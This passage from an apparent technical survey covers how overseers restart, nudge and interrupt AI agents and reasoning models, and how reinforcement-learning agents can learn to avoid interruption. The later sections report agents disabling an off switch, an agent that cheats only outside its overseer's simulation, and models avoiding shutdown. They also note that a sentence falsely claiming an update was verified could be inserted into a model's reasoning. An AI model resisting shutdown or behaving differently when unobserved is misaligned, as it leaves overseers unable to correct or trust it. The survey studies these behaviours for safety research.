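In practice, the overseer rarely knows F. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman studied this problem in 1993 for Las Vegas algorithms, which are randomized algorithms that always return a correct answer but take an unpredictable time to do so. They assumed that restarting takes no time. If F is known, the best strategy is to use the same well-chosen cutoff for every run. If F is unknown, they proposed cutoffs of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in any fixed unit of time. If the best strategy for a known F takes ℓ units on average, this sequence takes on average at most about a constant times ℓ log ℓ. No strategy designed without knowledge of F can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant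 factor.

Unlike a Las Vegas algorithm, a coding agent can finish with a wrong answer. The result therefore applies to coding agents only if T is the time to a correct answer and there is a way to check whether an answer is correct, such as a good set of tests.

### Slow attempts and slow tasks

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, so a new attempt has the same chances as the last one, whatever went wrong before. This is why M appears on both sides of the first equation.

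Now suppose that 70% of *tasks* always take 10 minutes and 30% always take 200. If each task runs once, the log of running times looks the same as before, and the mean without a cutoff is still 67 minutes. But with a 10-minute cutoff, the agent works on a slow task for 10 minutes, spends 5 minutes restarting, and repeats this forever. The cutoff doesn't help the fast tasks either, since they finish in 10 minutes anyway.

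The 1993 sequence eventually allows enough time, but it can take long to get there. With a unit of 10 minutes, the first cutoff long enough for a 200-minute task is the 63rd, and the task finishes after about 35 hours, including restarts. Doubling the cutoff after each failure would take about nine hours. Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007), in *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, address this difficulty by seeking one schedule that suits a set of problems whose running times may follow different distributions.

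When a coding agent is slow, the cause seems to lie more in the task than in the particular attempt. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness. It measured how strongly success depends on the task, on a scale where 0 means that attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 means that they always end the same way. The values ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. With an overall success rate of 70% and a value of 0.75, the chance that a restart succeeds after one failure is 0.7 × (1 − 0.75), or 17.5%, compared with 70% if attempts were independent. These figures measure success, not running time, so they are only indirect evidence about timeouts.

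Srinivasan and colleagues also used the recorded runs to simulate restarts. They stopped some runs after 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task, counting both attempts against one token budget. Letting the original run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 settings. In one of those 216, with a budget of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of the tasks, while restarting the less promising half of the runs solved 20.7%. Each replacement had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the project from scratch.

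This is good evidence against restarting runs that merely look unpromising, but weaker evidence about agents that are demonstrably stuck. The simulation selected runs at random or by predicted chance of success, so most of them were probably still working normally. Restarting an agent that has read the same file twenty times risks much less.

If restarting from nothing rarely helps, the overseer can change what the next attempt starts with. Wang, Lyu and colleagues gave the new agent an empty context but offered it the stopped agent's code edits, which it could inspect, apply or ignore. When their monitor stopped runs at the looser setting, ordinary restarts raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to only 66.8%, while restarts with the saved edits raised it to 71.8%. Of the runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake, 8.8% failed after a restart with the edits, compared with 27.5% after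 an ordinary restart. Restarts with the edits increased total token use by 43.8%, compared with 18.2% for ordinary restarts.

The overseer can also change the model. Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that gives each task to a small model first and restarts it on a larger one if the small model fails or runs out of time. The timeout is then useful even when the task itself is the problem, because the larger model is more likely to succeed. On 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, this used 16.4% less computing time than running the large model on everything, with no loss of accuracy. Sorting the tasks in advance by their human difficulty ratings would have saved only slightly more, 17.9%. However, hard tasks take longer because they have to run twice.

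## Automatic nudges for coding agents at Meta

A nudge, unlike a restart, lets a stuck agent keep its work. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that automatically nudges the coding agents Meta's developers use, and report how it performed on live traffic.

### How Wink works

The agents run inside a code editor, where they explain, write and review code for thousands of developers. While an agent works, Wink goes through four steps:

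1. At fixed intervals (every five steps in one of the tests), it sends the trajectory so far to a second language model.
2. The second model decides whether the agent is misbehaving and, if so, in what way.
3. If the agent is misbehaving, Wink generates written guidance, usually a few dos and don'ts that push the agent to reconsider and try something else.
4. After each of the agent's actions, Wink checks whether guidance is ready. If it is, Wink adds the text to the context inside tags that mark it as a system reminder, and the agent reads it before its next step. The developer does not see it.

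The agent never waits for the second model, so the checks do not slow it down. However, the agent may have moved on by the time the guidance arrives. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents had already recovered by then, which made the message redundant.

Wink looks for three kinds of misbehaviour, which the team identified by reading hundreds of trajectories, including many that developers had marked "Dislike". *Specification drift* means the agent departs from its instructions or makes changes nobody requested. *Reasoning problems* are loops, such as three or more similar tool calls in a row, repeated edits to one file, or long reasoning that makes no progress. *Tool-call failures* are repeated calls with wrong arguments, or errors the agent ignores. A language model makes the judgement, so Wink can in principle recognise a loop even when the agent keeps rewording its thoughts, which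 a rule-based detector would miss.

In one case of specification drift, a developer asked for a thorough review with a particular review tool. The agent instead began to collect the changes and read the code itself. Wink sent a message naming the tool and the setting to use, and the agent then ran the review as requested.

The team measured how common such problems are by running classifiers, also based on language models, on about 43,000 trajectories from five weeks of use. The classifiers found at least one misbehaviour in 29.2% of the trajectories. Failure to follow instructions was the most common (16.0%), followed by tool-call failures (14.0%), unrequested changes (6.6%) and loops (5.2%). The team required a precision of at least 80%, so up to a fifth of these detections could be false alarms.

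Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, followed instructions better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but looped more often, in 3.6% of its trajectories compared with 2.2% for Sonnet. Developers may have given Opus harder tasks, which could explain the difference.

### Recovery after a nudge

The team then collected 10,554 trajectories in which Wink had intervened, and had another language model judge each one by reading up to 15 steps past the nudge. The judge counted the agent as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the work was clearly moving forward.

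| Misbehaviour | Recovered, conversations with one nudge | Recovered, conversations with several nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 94.3% of 963 | 73.8% of 2,414 |
| Tool-call failures | 91.6% of 2,604 | 87.9% of 1,531 |
| Specification drift | 87.8% of 1,627 | 78.5% of 1,415 |
| All | 90.9% of 5,194 | 79.1% of 5,360 |

Recovery from reasoning problems falls by more than 20 percentage points between the two columns, while recovery from tool-call failures falls by less than four. An agent that called a tool with a wrong argument needs only the correct argument, but an agent may be stuck in a loop because it has no better approach to try. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the conversations with several nudges involved more complex tasks.

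How the team sorted the conversations probably also contributes to the gap. If an agent keeps looping after its first nudge, Wink is likely to catch it at a later check and nudge it again, which moves the conversation into the right-hand column. That leaves the left-hand column with agents that seemed to recover after one nudge. Across both columns, the recovery rate is 84.9%, or 79.6% for reasoning problems alone.

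The judge made mistakes too. When the team checked tens of its verdicts by hand, 85.7% of the recoveries it had reported were genuine. But it was instructed to count unclear cases as failures, so not all its errors favoured Wink.

### The controlled tests

Two further tests compared agents that received nudges with agents that did not. In the smaller test, Wink ran on part of the traffic in "shadow mode", where it looked for misbehaviour but sent the agent no guidance. It found misbehaviour in 18.61% of 3,864 checks in shadow mode and in 15.14% of 4,168 checks when it also sent guidance. The nudges reduced the rate by about a fifth.

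By the team's statistical test, the probability of such a difference arising by chance is about 3 in 100,000. The test assumes that the checks are independent, but an agent that loops for twenty steps can fail four checks in a row. The checks came from only 711 trajectories in shadow mode and 759 with guidance, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests, though it still points towards a real effect.

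The larger test ran for 15 days and split live traffic in half. With Wink switched on, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, a relative reduction of 4.2%. Agents used 5.3% fewer tokens per session, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. Running time fell by 4.3%, but that could be due to chance.

These effects can't be compared directly with the 91% recovery rate, which covers only conversations in which Wink intervened. The live test averages over every session, including the majority in which nothing went wrong. If the whole saving in tokens came from the 29% of trajectories with a misbehaviour, and if those normally used as many tokens as the rest, it would amount to about 18% of their tokens. That would be worthwhile, but far less than a 91% recovery rate might suggest. None of the measures shows whether the finished code was correct.

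### Why a recovery rate overstates the effect

The effect of a nudge is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose Wink nudges 100 looping agents and 91 recover. If 80 of them would have recovered anyway, the nudge raised recovery by 11 percentage points. Using the recovery rate without a control group to measure the effect would attribute all 91 recoveries to the nudge.

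Agents often recover without help. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, escaped 62% of its loops on the easy Wikipedia tasks. False alarms also raise the recovery rate, because an agent that was never stuck will usually be judged recovered 15 steps later. The shadow-mode runs could have shown how often agents recover without a nudge if the same judge had assessed the 15 steps after each misbehaviour that Wink detected but did not act on. Nanda and colleagues report only how often misbehaviour occurred in those runs.

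Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) made such a comparison on a small scale in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*. They ran one loop detector on the records of coding agents that had received nudges and of agents that had worked alone on the same tasks. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same loop came back later in the run after 14 of 28 detections with nudges and after 22 of 36 without. Looking only at the nudged agents would suggest that nudges ended half the loops for good, but 39% ended for good without one. The difference of 11 points comes from so few cases that it could be chance. With Qwen3-Coder-Plus the difference was larger (6 of 17 loops came back with nudges, 12 of 19 without), but the sample was even smaller.

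Ending a loop also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues ran agents on 90 bug fixes with four styles of nudge and without any, for 1,350 runs in total. The agents made a substantive correction after 61.6% to 90.9% of justified warnings about a longer detour, but they fixed about as many bugs as they did without nudges.

Some nudges do harm, which a recovery rate also doesn't measure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran the same tasks with and without interventions and counted how many failures became successes and how many successes became failures. One intervention only warned the agent that it was likely to fail. On questions that require several facts, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 34.7%. The small model that issued the warnings was good at predicting failure, so poor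 detection does not explain the drop. An interruption can do little harm to an agent that is already failing. In a household simulation that Qwen-3-8B almost always failed, the same kind of warning raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

### Why some agents did not recover

Members of the Wink team read a random sample of the unsuccessful trajectories and sorted them by cause:

| Reason the agent did not recover | Share |
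|---|---|
| It ignored the guidance | 37% |
| It ended the task too early | 22% |
| The editor or a tool was broken | 19% |
| It faced a merge conflict that was hard to resolve | 11% |
| It misjudged its own state | 11% |

A better-worded message might have helped some of the agents that ignored the guidance or stopped too early, but it would not have fixed a broken editor. Telling an agent that it is stuck also does not give it the ability to resolve a merge conflict, which requires working out how two clashing sets of changes to the same code should fit together.

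Agents may also follow advice for a while and then stop. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 173 runs in which an agent received written guidance at the start, recording when the agent first broke a specific instruction, such as not to call a certain tool. At first 99% of the agents complied, but only 71% still did by the fifth tool call, and fewer than half by the thirteenth. A check soon after a nudge would therefore miss some agents that later go back to their old behaviour.

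Agents seem less likely to reject advice outright when it is specific to the bug. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents regular advice from a second model and examined 284 runs that still failed, excluding those that ran out of steps. The agent disregarded good advice altogether in only 2.8% of these runs, but in 39.4% it accepted good advice and did not carry it through. In most of the remaining failures, the adviser had misdiagnosed the bug (26.8%) or found the cause but recommended a faulty or vague repair (22.9%).

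### Telling an agent that it can finish

The simplest useful nudge tells an agent to stop working. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes genetic data in 16 steps, from raw DNA sequences to a short list of genetic markers. It uses an open 30-billion-parameter model that runs on the laboratory's own computer. The model often kept repeating a tool call after its work was complete. Across 16 runs of the workflow, it used up its 200-call limit six times on a step whose output files were already finished.

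The software therefore checks for identical calls in a row. When it finds them, it sends the model a message to stop using tools and write the summary that each step requires. This message appeared 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the model continued until it reached the call limit.

Of the 12 steps in which the loop ended, eight succeeded and four failed. Three of the failures occurred in the same step, which combines the sequences into a catalogue of genetic locations. That step never succeeded, even though the nudge ended the loop every time. The nudge worked well when the model had finished and only needed to report, but it could not complete unfinished work. Reporting a failure promptly is still better than making another hundred identical calls, because the software can then retry the step or pass it to a separate repair agent.

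Guo and colleagues also replayed the control software with two simulated models. The "responsive" one repeats a call until it receives a nudge. It ran to the limit without nudges and stopped at the fourth turn with one or more. The "resistant" one ignores every nudge and always ran to the limit. Because the researchers programmed both responses, the replay shows that the software delivers the message and that the limit still works when the message fails, but not how often a real model would respond. The only evidence on that is the 12 out of 14 result, which has no control group.

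### Rules for staying silent

If advice fades from an agent's behaviour, the obvious remedy is to repeat it, but too many reminders can disrupt an agent that is doing well. AgentTether tries to balance the two. It gives an agent that has failed a task up to three more attempts, each with written guidance about what went wrong before. During these attempts it can also add reminders, subject to three restrictions:

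- It needs evidence. There must be a specific sign of trouble, such as the same call with the same arguments, and the correction must follow from the current guidance or from the record of earlier attempts.
- It has to wait between interventions. Reminders about unfinished actions can begin only after five steps and five tool calls, and the agent receives at most three of them per run.
- It chooses the mildest correction available, and it stops once the agent has done everything the guidance asked for. After the agent has made an expected change, such as posting a deposit to a customer's account, only a repeated call can trigger another message.

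Zhao and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service. In banking, the hardest part, the agent Qwen3.7-max failed 83 tasks on its first attempt. Plain retries solved 22 of them, so again many failures disappeared without any advice. Guidance at the start of each retry raised the number to 39, and reminders during the run raised it to 49.

The ten extra tasks are a net figure: reminders helped with 13 tasks that guidance alone had not solved, but three tasks succeeded only without them. The agents received an average of 11.3 interventions per task in the 13 successes and 29.3 in the three failures. In the failures, the system kept warning about an action that the task required, and the agent made new plans instead of carrying it out. These cases suggest that the waiting rules were not strict enough, although three is a very small sample and a run that is going badly also gives the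 system more reasons to intervene. On 14 failed airline tasks, reminders helped with two and hurt two.

### When the agent cannot use the advice

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and operates a desktop with clicks and keystrokes. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) compared two ways of getting such agents out of loops, using 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and a 50-step limit.

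The first method was a nudge, in which the model inspected its own recent steps and, if it found a loop, wrote down the evidence, the actions to avoid and a direction to try. The software added this to the context with the instruction that the next action "must change approach". In 61.5% of cases the agent still repeated exactly the same action, and 92.8% of the runs that received the message failed. For example, when an agent kept clicking a switch that would not turn on, the message only repeated the instruction to turn it on.

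CANDID changes the agent's next action directly instead of trying to persuade the model to change it. Simple rules flag a possible loop, and the model confirms that it is making no progress. The software then prompts the model for four possible next actions, deletes any that would continue the loop and lets the model choose from the rest. In one case, an agent kept pressing the keys for "paste" although there was nothing to paste. The alternatives included typing the web address directly.

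This works because the model can often produce a better action than the one it takes. When the software requested four actions from the model during a suspected loop, all four differed in 47.7% of cases and were identical in 8.4%.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.3% |
| Loop-breaking prompt | 37.0% |
| CANDID | 38.8% |

The results in the table slightly overstate the benefit of breaking loops, because CANDID also makes it harder for the agent to declare a task finished too soon. When a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, used only the part that deals with loops, its success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8%. Most tasks still failed with either the full system or the loop component alone, and removing a repeated action helps only if one of the alternatives moves the task forward.

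In the CANDID comparison, the stuck model wrote its own advice. AgentTether's banking tests included a similar method, where the agent reflected on its failed attempt before trying again. The agent solved 22 of the 83 tasks this way, the same number as with plain retries. It solved 39 with guidance from a different model that had an analysis of where the run had gone wrong.

An adviser that knows more than the agent can make a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues built a version of Wink that pauses the agent every five steps and always gives advice. With GPT-5.2 as the adviser, an agent based on the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 34% of 300 software issues, compared with 17% on its own. Their own system, Cadence, which varies the timing and can reject a proposed action, raised this to 42.3%. Cadence added only 4.7 points when the agent used GPT-5-mini, which solved 48.3% of the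 issues alone. This is partly because GPT-5-mini finished in fewer steps, leaving fewer chances to advise it, but it probably also had less to learn from the adviser.

A nudge therefore works only if the agent can act on the advice and the advice gives it something it lacked, even if that is only permission to finish. Telling the coding agent stuck on dates.py to "stop rereading the file" is unlikely to be enough, because the agent still attributes the fault to that file. Telling it that "the date format comes from the settings file" gives it somewhere else to look, but the adviser has to find that out first.

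## Interrupting a model in the middle of its reasoning

Wink delivers its messages between an agent's actions. But a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, can produce thousands of tokens before its next action, so an overseer may have to interrupt it mid-reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how such interruptions affect the answer. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

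The researchers first let a model solve each problem without interruption and recorded its reasoning. They cut the record at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and had the model continue from there. The main experiments used three open models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder problems) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME (a difficult American competition for school students), and the programming problems came from LiveCodeBench.

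### Forcing an answer

In one test, the researchers inserted the marker that closes the reasoning, forcing the model to answer at once. Accuracy mostly rose the more the model had already reasoned. Magistral was a partial exception, as it did slightly better on programming problems when cut off late than when not interrupted.

According to the project page of *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupting models even halfway through their reasoning reduced accuracy only slightly. But the models often stayed accurate by continuing to reason inside the answer, which the researchers call *reasoning leakage*. After early interruptions on AIME and LiveCodeBench, answers were up to ten times as long as usual. In one program, the model wrote "So I'm stuck again" among dozens of lines of comments in which it tried one condition after another.

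In a stricter version of the test, the model also had to continue from a prewritten opening to its answer, such as the start of the box that holds a mathematical result. This shortened the mathematics answers and made them much less accurate, which suggests that the model had relied heavily on the leaked reasoning. It had little effect on programming, where the model could still reason in comments. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, sometimes answered and then kept reasoning. When asked for a person's age, it gave 12, added a step-by-step explanation and finished with 24.

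An overseer who wants to save time or tokens therefore has to limit the answer as well as the reasoning.

### Asking the model to hurry

Another type of interruption was an instruction to finish quickly, after which the model could keep reasoning. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less afterwards, while the length of Magistral's output barely changed. Accuracy stayed close to normal on the easier mathematics problems but fell by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

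The main reason was that models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately. The researchers call this *panic* and count a case whenever a model closes its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context. When the request came 30% of the way through, panic accounted for over 90% of the new errors.

One AIME problem asks for the chance that a lottery player has won the grand prize, given that she has won some prize. GPT-OSS had worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that only one wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. After being asked to hurry, it wrote that it had everything it needed, closed its reasoning and then simplified the fraction to 1/105. A few more lines of checking would probably have caught the error.

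Panic was less common when the request came late. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of runs at the 30% cut and in 4.6% at the 90% cut. But a late request can save few tokens, and it sometimes made the output longer because the model spent extra tokens on the request itself. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often, in 52.8% of runs, compared with about 31% for the 20-billion-parameter version.

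### Giving the model new information

To test corrections, the researchers altered each problem and later inserted an update that restored the original. For example, a jury might award scores from 0 to y in the altered problem, and the update would correct the minimum to 1. The researchers told the models in their instructions that updates might arrive, but accuracy still fell by up to 60% when the update came late.

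When the update came 30% of the way through the model's reasoning, about 80% of the errors involved what the researchers call *self-doubt*, in which the model questioned whether the update was right or kept working on the original problem. GPT-OSS did this much less than the other two models. The 80% is approximate because another language model classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' in 88% of the 50 cases they checked.

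The remedy was to add a short passage after the update, written as if it were part of the model's own reasoning. Its central sentence was "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." The passage eliminated self-doubt on GSM8K and MATH-500, and a paraphrase worked equally well. The remedy helped less on AIME, and Qwen3 still handled updates to programming problems badly.

GPT-OSS did much better on programming. With the added passage, its accuracy hardly depended on when the update arrived, and it never used more than 110% of the tokens of an uninterrupted run. Restarting after an update at the 90% mark would have taken about 190%.

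However, the model had not verified anything, and anyone who can write into its reasoning could attach the same sentence to a false update. Doubt can also be useful. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that short expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" helped models recover from disruptions to their reasoning, although recovery could make the reasoning much longer. It makes sense to add the confirming sentence only when the harness has checked where the update came from.

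### What an unnecessary interruption costs

Wu and colleagues interrupted ordinary runs, without selecting ones in which the model was stuck. Their results therefore measure the harm from interrupting productive work, but not how much a forced answer or a correction would help a stuck model.

Forcing an answer mid-reasoning did the most harm on AIME problems that normally required a moderate amount of reasoning. It did almost no harm on the problems with the shortest reasoning, where the models needed little of it, and little harm on those with the longest, where the models usually failed anyway. On the mathematics problems, letting Qwen3-8B finish its paragraph before forcing an answer or giving it an update made little difference.

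An overseer watching a live run also cannot tell whether the model is 30% or 90% of the way through its reasoning. The researchers could tell because they had already recorded each run and knew how long it was.

An agent that acts on its environment may have to revise its earlier actions as well as its reasoning, because those actions stay in effect. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models on 165 web tasks. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. In a failed run, the agent received the message but left the old starting point in the route form, so its answer was for the wrong trip.

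Claude Opus 4.5 completed more tasks when such additions came late, probably because it could reuse its earlier work. Its completion rate rose from 47.3% when they arrived 20% of the way through to 57.0% when they arrived at 80%, while DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 30.3% to 24.2%. The figures for the weaker models need some caution, since three rows for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are identical.

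The original requests lacked a necessary detail, so few tasks would have succeeded without an interruption to add it. Few tasks failed because of the interruption. Opus completed 22 tasks without the added detail and failed one of them when it received the detail. Mistral-Large-3 completed 14 without it and failed five of those when it received it. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

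### How an agent can learn to avoid interruption

None of these interruptions changed the models' weights, so their effects ended with the run. Interrupting an agent that is still being trained, though, can change what it learns. In a simulation in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent earned its reward by staying in one place, and an overseer could use a button to move it away. The agent learned by trial and error to walk to the button, disable it and return. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for agents that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse, and that cannot tamper with those controls.

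In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods that do not teach an agent to avoid or seek interruptions. They imagine a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. Whenever it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. The robot earns nothing from the interrupted trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes carried in.

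They make the problem precise with an agent that has two states and two actions:

- In state 1, action *a* earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1.
- In state 2, *a* earns 1 and *b* earns 0.

Each reward counts half as much as it would one step earlier, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a total value of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Always choosing *b* in state 1 yields only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent should choose *a*.

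Now suppose an overseer forces the agent to take *b* half the time it is in state 2. Choosing *a* is then worth less than 1.75. If the agent treats the interruptions as part of the task, it does better by always choosing *b* in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

### Why Q-learning ignores a forced action and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target, which combines the reward r with the value of an action in the next state s′. The factor γ, here 0.5, sets how much later rewards count.

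- **Q-learning** uses the best available next action: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).
- **Sarsa** uses the next action that the agent actually takes: r + γ × Q(s′, a′).

Suppose the agent has learned the correct values for the uninterrupted task. In state 2, *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and *b* is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent now takes *a* in state 1 and arrives in state 2.

| What happens in state 2 | Q-learning's target for *a* in state 1 | Sarsa's target for *a* in state 1 |
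|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses *a* | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| The overseer forces *b* | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

With Q-learning, the forced action doesn't affect the estimate for *a* in state 1. It does update the estimate for *b* in state 2, but only with the true consequences of *b*, which are the same whoever chose it. With Sarsa, the target averages 1.75 if the overseer intervenes half the time. That is less than the 1.8 the agent can get by always choosing *b*, so the agent learns to stay in state 1.

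Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change to Sarsa. The update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of the forced action.

Their guarantee for Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa needs several conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed bounds, and the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate.
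- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, while its own choices gradually settle on the actions with the highest estimates.
- An interruption sometimes fails to take effect, so that it cannot permanently block exploration. The probability that it works must approach 1 over time.

The last condition is awkward for a stop button. One permitted schedule sets the probability of interruption at time t to 1 − c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the button would still fail in about 7% of attempts after a million steps. A smaller c makes it more reliable but slows exploration. The guarantee also covers only what the agent learns in the long run, so the agent could still avoid interruption earlier in training.

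Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result for Q-learning extends to policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient, a common policy-search method, with Sarsa as unsafe without modification. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, so they cannot rely on the Q-learning result.

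### Later replies and extensions

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road. Giving each car a learning method that is safe for a single agent does not prevent this. The paper's proposed solution is to detect interruptions and exclude the affected observations from the cars' learning.

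Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that learning *on-policy*, which means learning the value of the behaviour the agent is currently following, is not the deciding factor in the danger, although Orseau and Armstrong's contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa could suggest that it is. They tested two on-policy versions of Sarsa. "Virtual" Sarsa updates with the action the agent would have chosen, and "empirical" Sarsa with the one that was carried out. They also tested an evolution strategy, which keeps changes to the agent that increase its total reward.

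In one test, the agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, which then made many of its actions random.

| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No method worked well in both tests. An agent that ignores interference with its actions has no incentive to resist an overseer, but also none to avoid damaging itself. Designers can get both right if they can treat the drunkenness as part of the environment and the off switch as an outside intervention.

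Langlois and Everitt also gave the agents a chance to cheat under an overseer who simulated their behaviour and stopped any agent that cheated in the simulation. The evolution strategy produced an agent that cheated only outside the simulation. The Q-learning agent cheated in the simulation too, so the overseer kept catching it. It earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it exposed the flaw in its reward.

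Another approach is to change the agent's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) rewrites a goal so that the agent has no reason to resist updates or shutdown. In a coding test with three language models, the rewritten goal stopped the models from trying to avoid shutdown for cheating. The researchers gave the models this goal as an instruction, so the test does not show whether training would produce the same behaviour.

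### Length limits in the training of language models

Developers interrupt a language model during training when its answer reaches the maximum length, and they usually penalise the unfinished answer. According to *DAPO* (2025), a paper describing a training system for reasoning models, this can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. One alternative is *masking*, which leaves unfinished answers out of the training update.

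Masking seems to help most when the limit is too short for good answers. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking improved mathematics training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but that training without it worked better at about 32,000. This is probably because a generous limit mostly cuts off answers that were not making progress. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a growing share of some models' over-long answers were repetitive and could not end normally. Masking such answers removes a penalty that could teach the model not to loop.

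The evidence for short limits is mixed. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of answers initially exceeded a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Penalising them taught the model to use fewer tokens without reducing its ability to benefit from longer limits later. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which so many good answers reached the limit that masking them discarded most of the training data, and learning stalled until the limit was raised.

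Developers face the same choice when they train an agent on runs that a timeout has ended. Penalising those runs may teach the agent to rush if many of them were productive, but if most were stuck in loops, leaving them out misses a chance to teach the agent to break out.

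## Judging when to step in

In the experiments so far, researchers or fixed rules determined when to interrupt. A person running several agents at once has to decide without such a rule, and cannot watch the others while helping one. Robotics researchers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed. In *supervisory control*, as they call it, a person instructs machines, lets them work alone and steps in when one needs help.

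### How many robots one person can supervise

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes the supervisor's workload with two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back to its best performance. Interaction time includes the time spent finding out what the robot has been doing, while its performance may still be falling.

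Together they give the *fan-out*, the number of identical, independent robots that one person can manage:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first works alone, and the 1 is the first robot. If a robot works acceptably for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the person can help five others in the meantime, so the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. Each robot takes 2 minutes in every 12, or a sixth of the person's time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this share the robot's attention demand and define fan-out as 1 divided by it.

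With six robots the supervisor has no time to spare, and the robots would have to need help strictly in turn. If two need it at once, one has to wait. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, give a version of the formula by Cummings and colleagues that includes this waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 3 minutes for attention, the fan-out is 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3, half the earlier figure.

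Crandall and Cummings compared both formulas with the performance of twelve people directing teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. In each eight-minute session, the robots had to find objects in a maze and carry them out, and any robot still inside at the end was lost. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. But teams of six and eight lost more robots than smaller teams, so the best size was between four and six.

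Neither formula predicted this reliably. The simpler one gave higher answers when the measurements came from larger teams. People with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened the neglect time, while people with eight tended to leave each robot alone until it reached its goal. The formula with waiting time gave steadier answers, but they were too low, possibly because it counts a robot's waiting as time taken from the supervisor, who may be helping another robot meanwhile. The researchers estimated that supervisors of larger teams were also worse at choosing which robot to help next.

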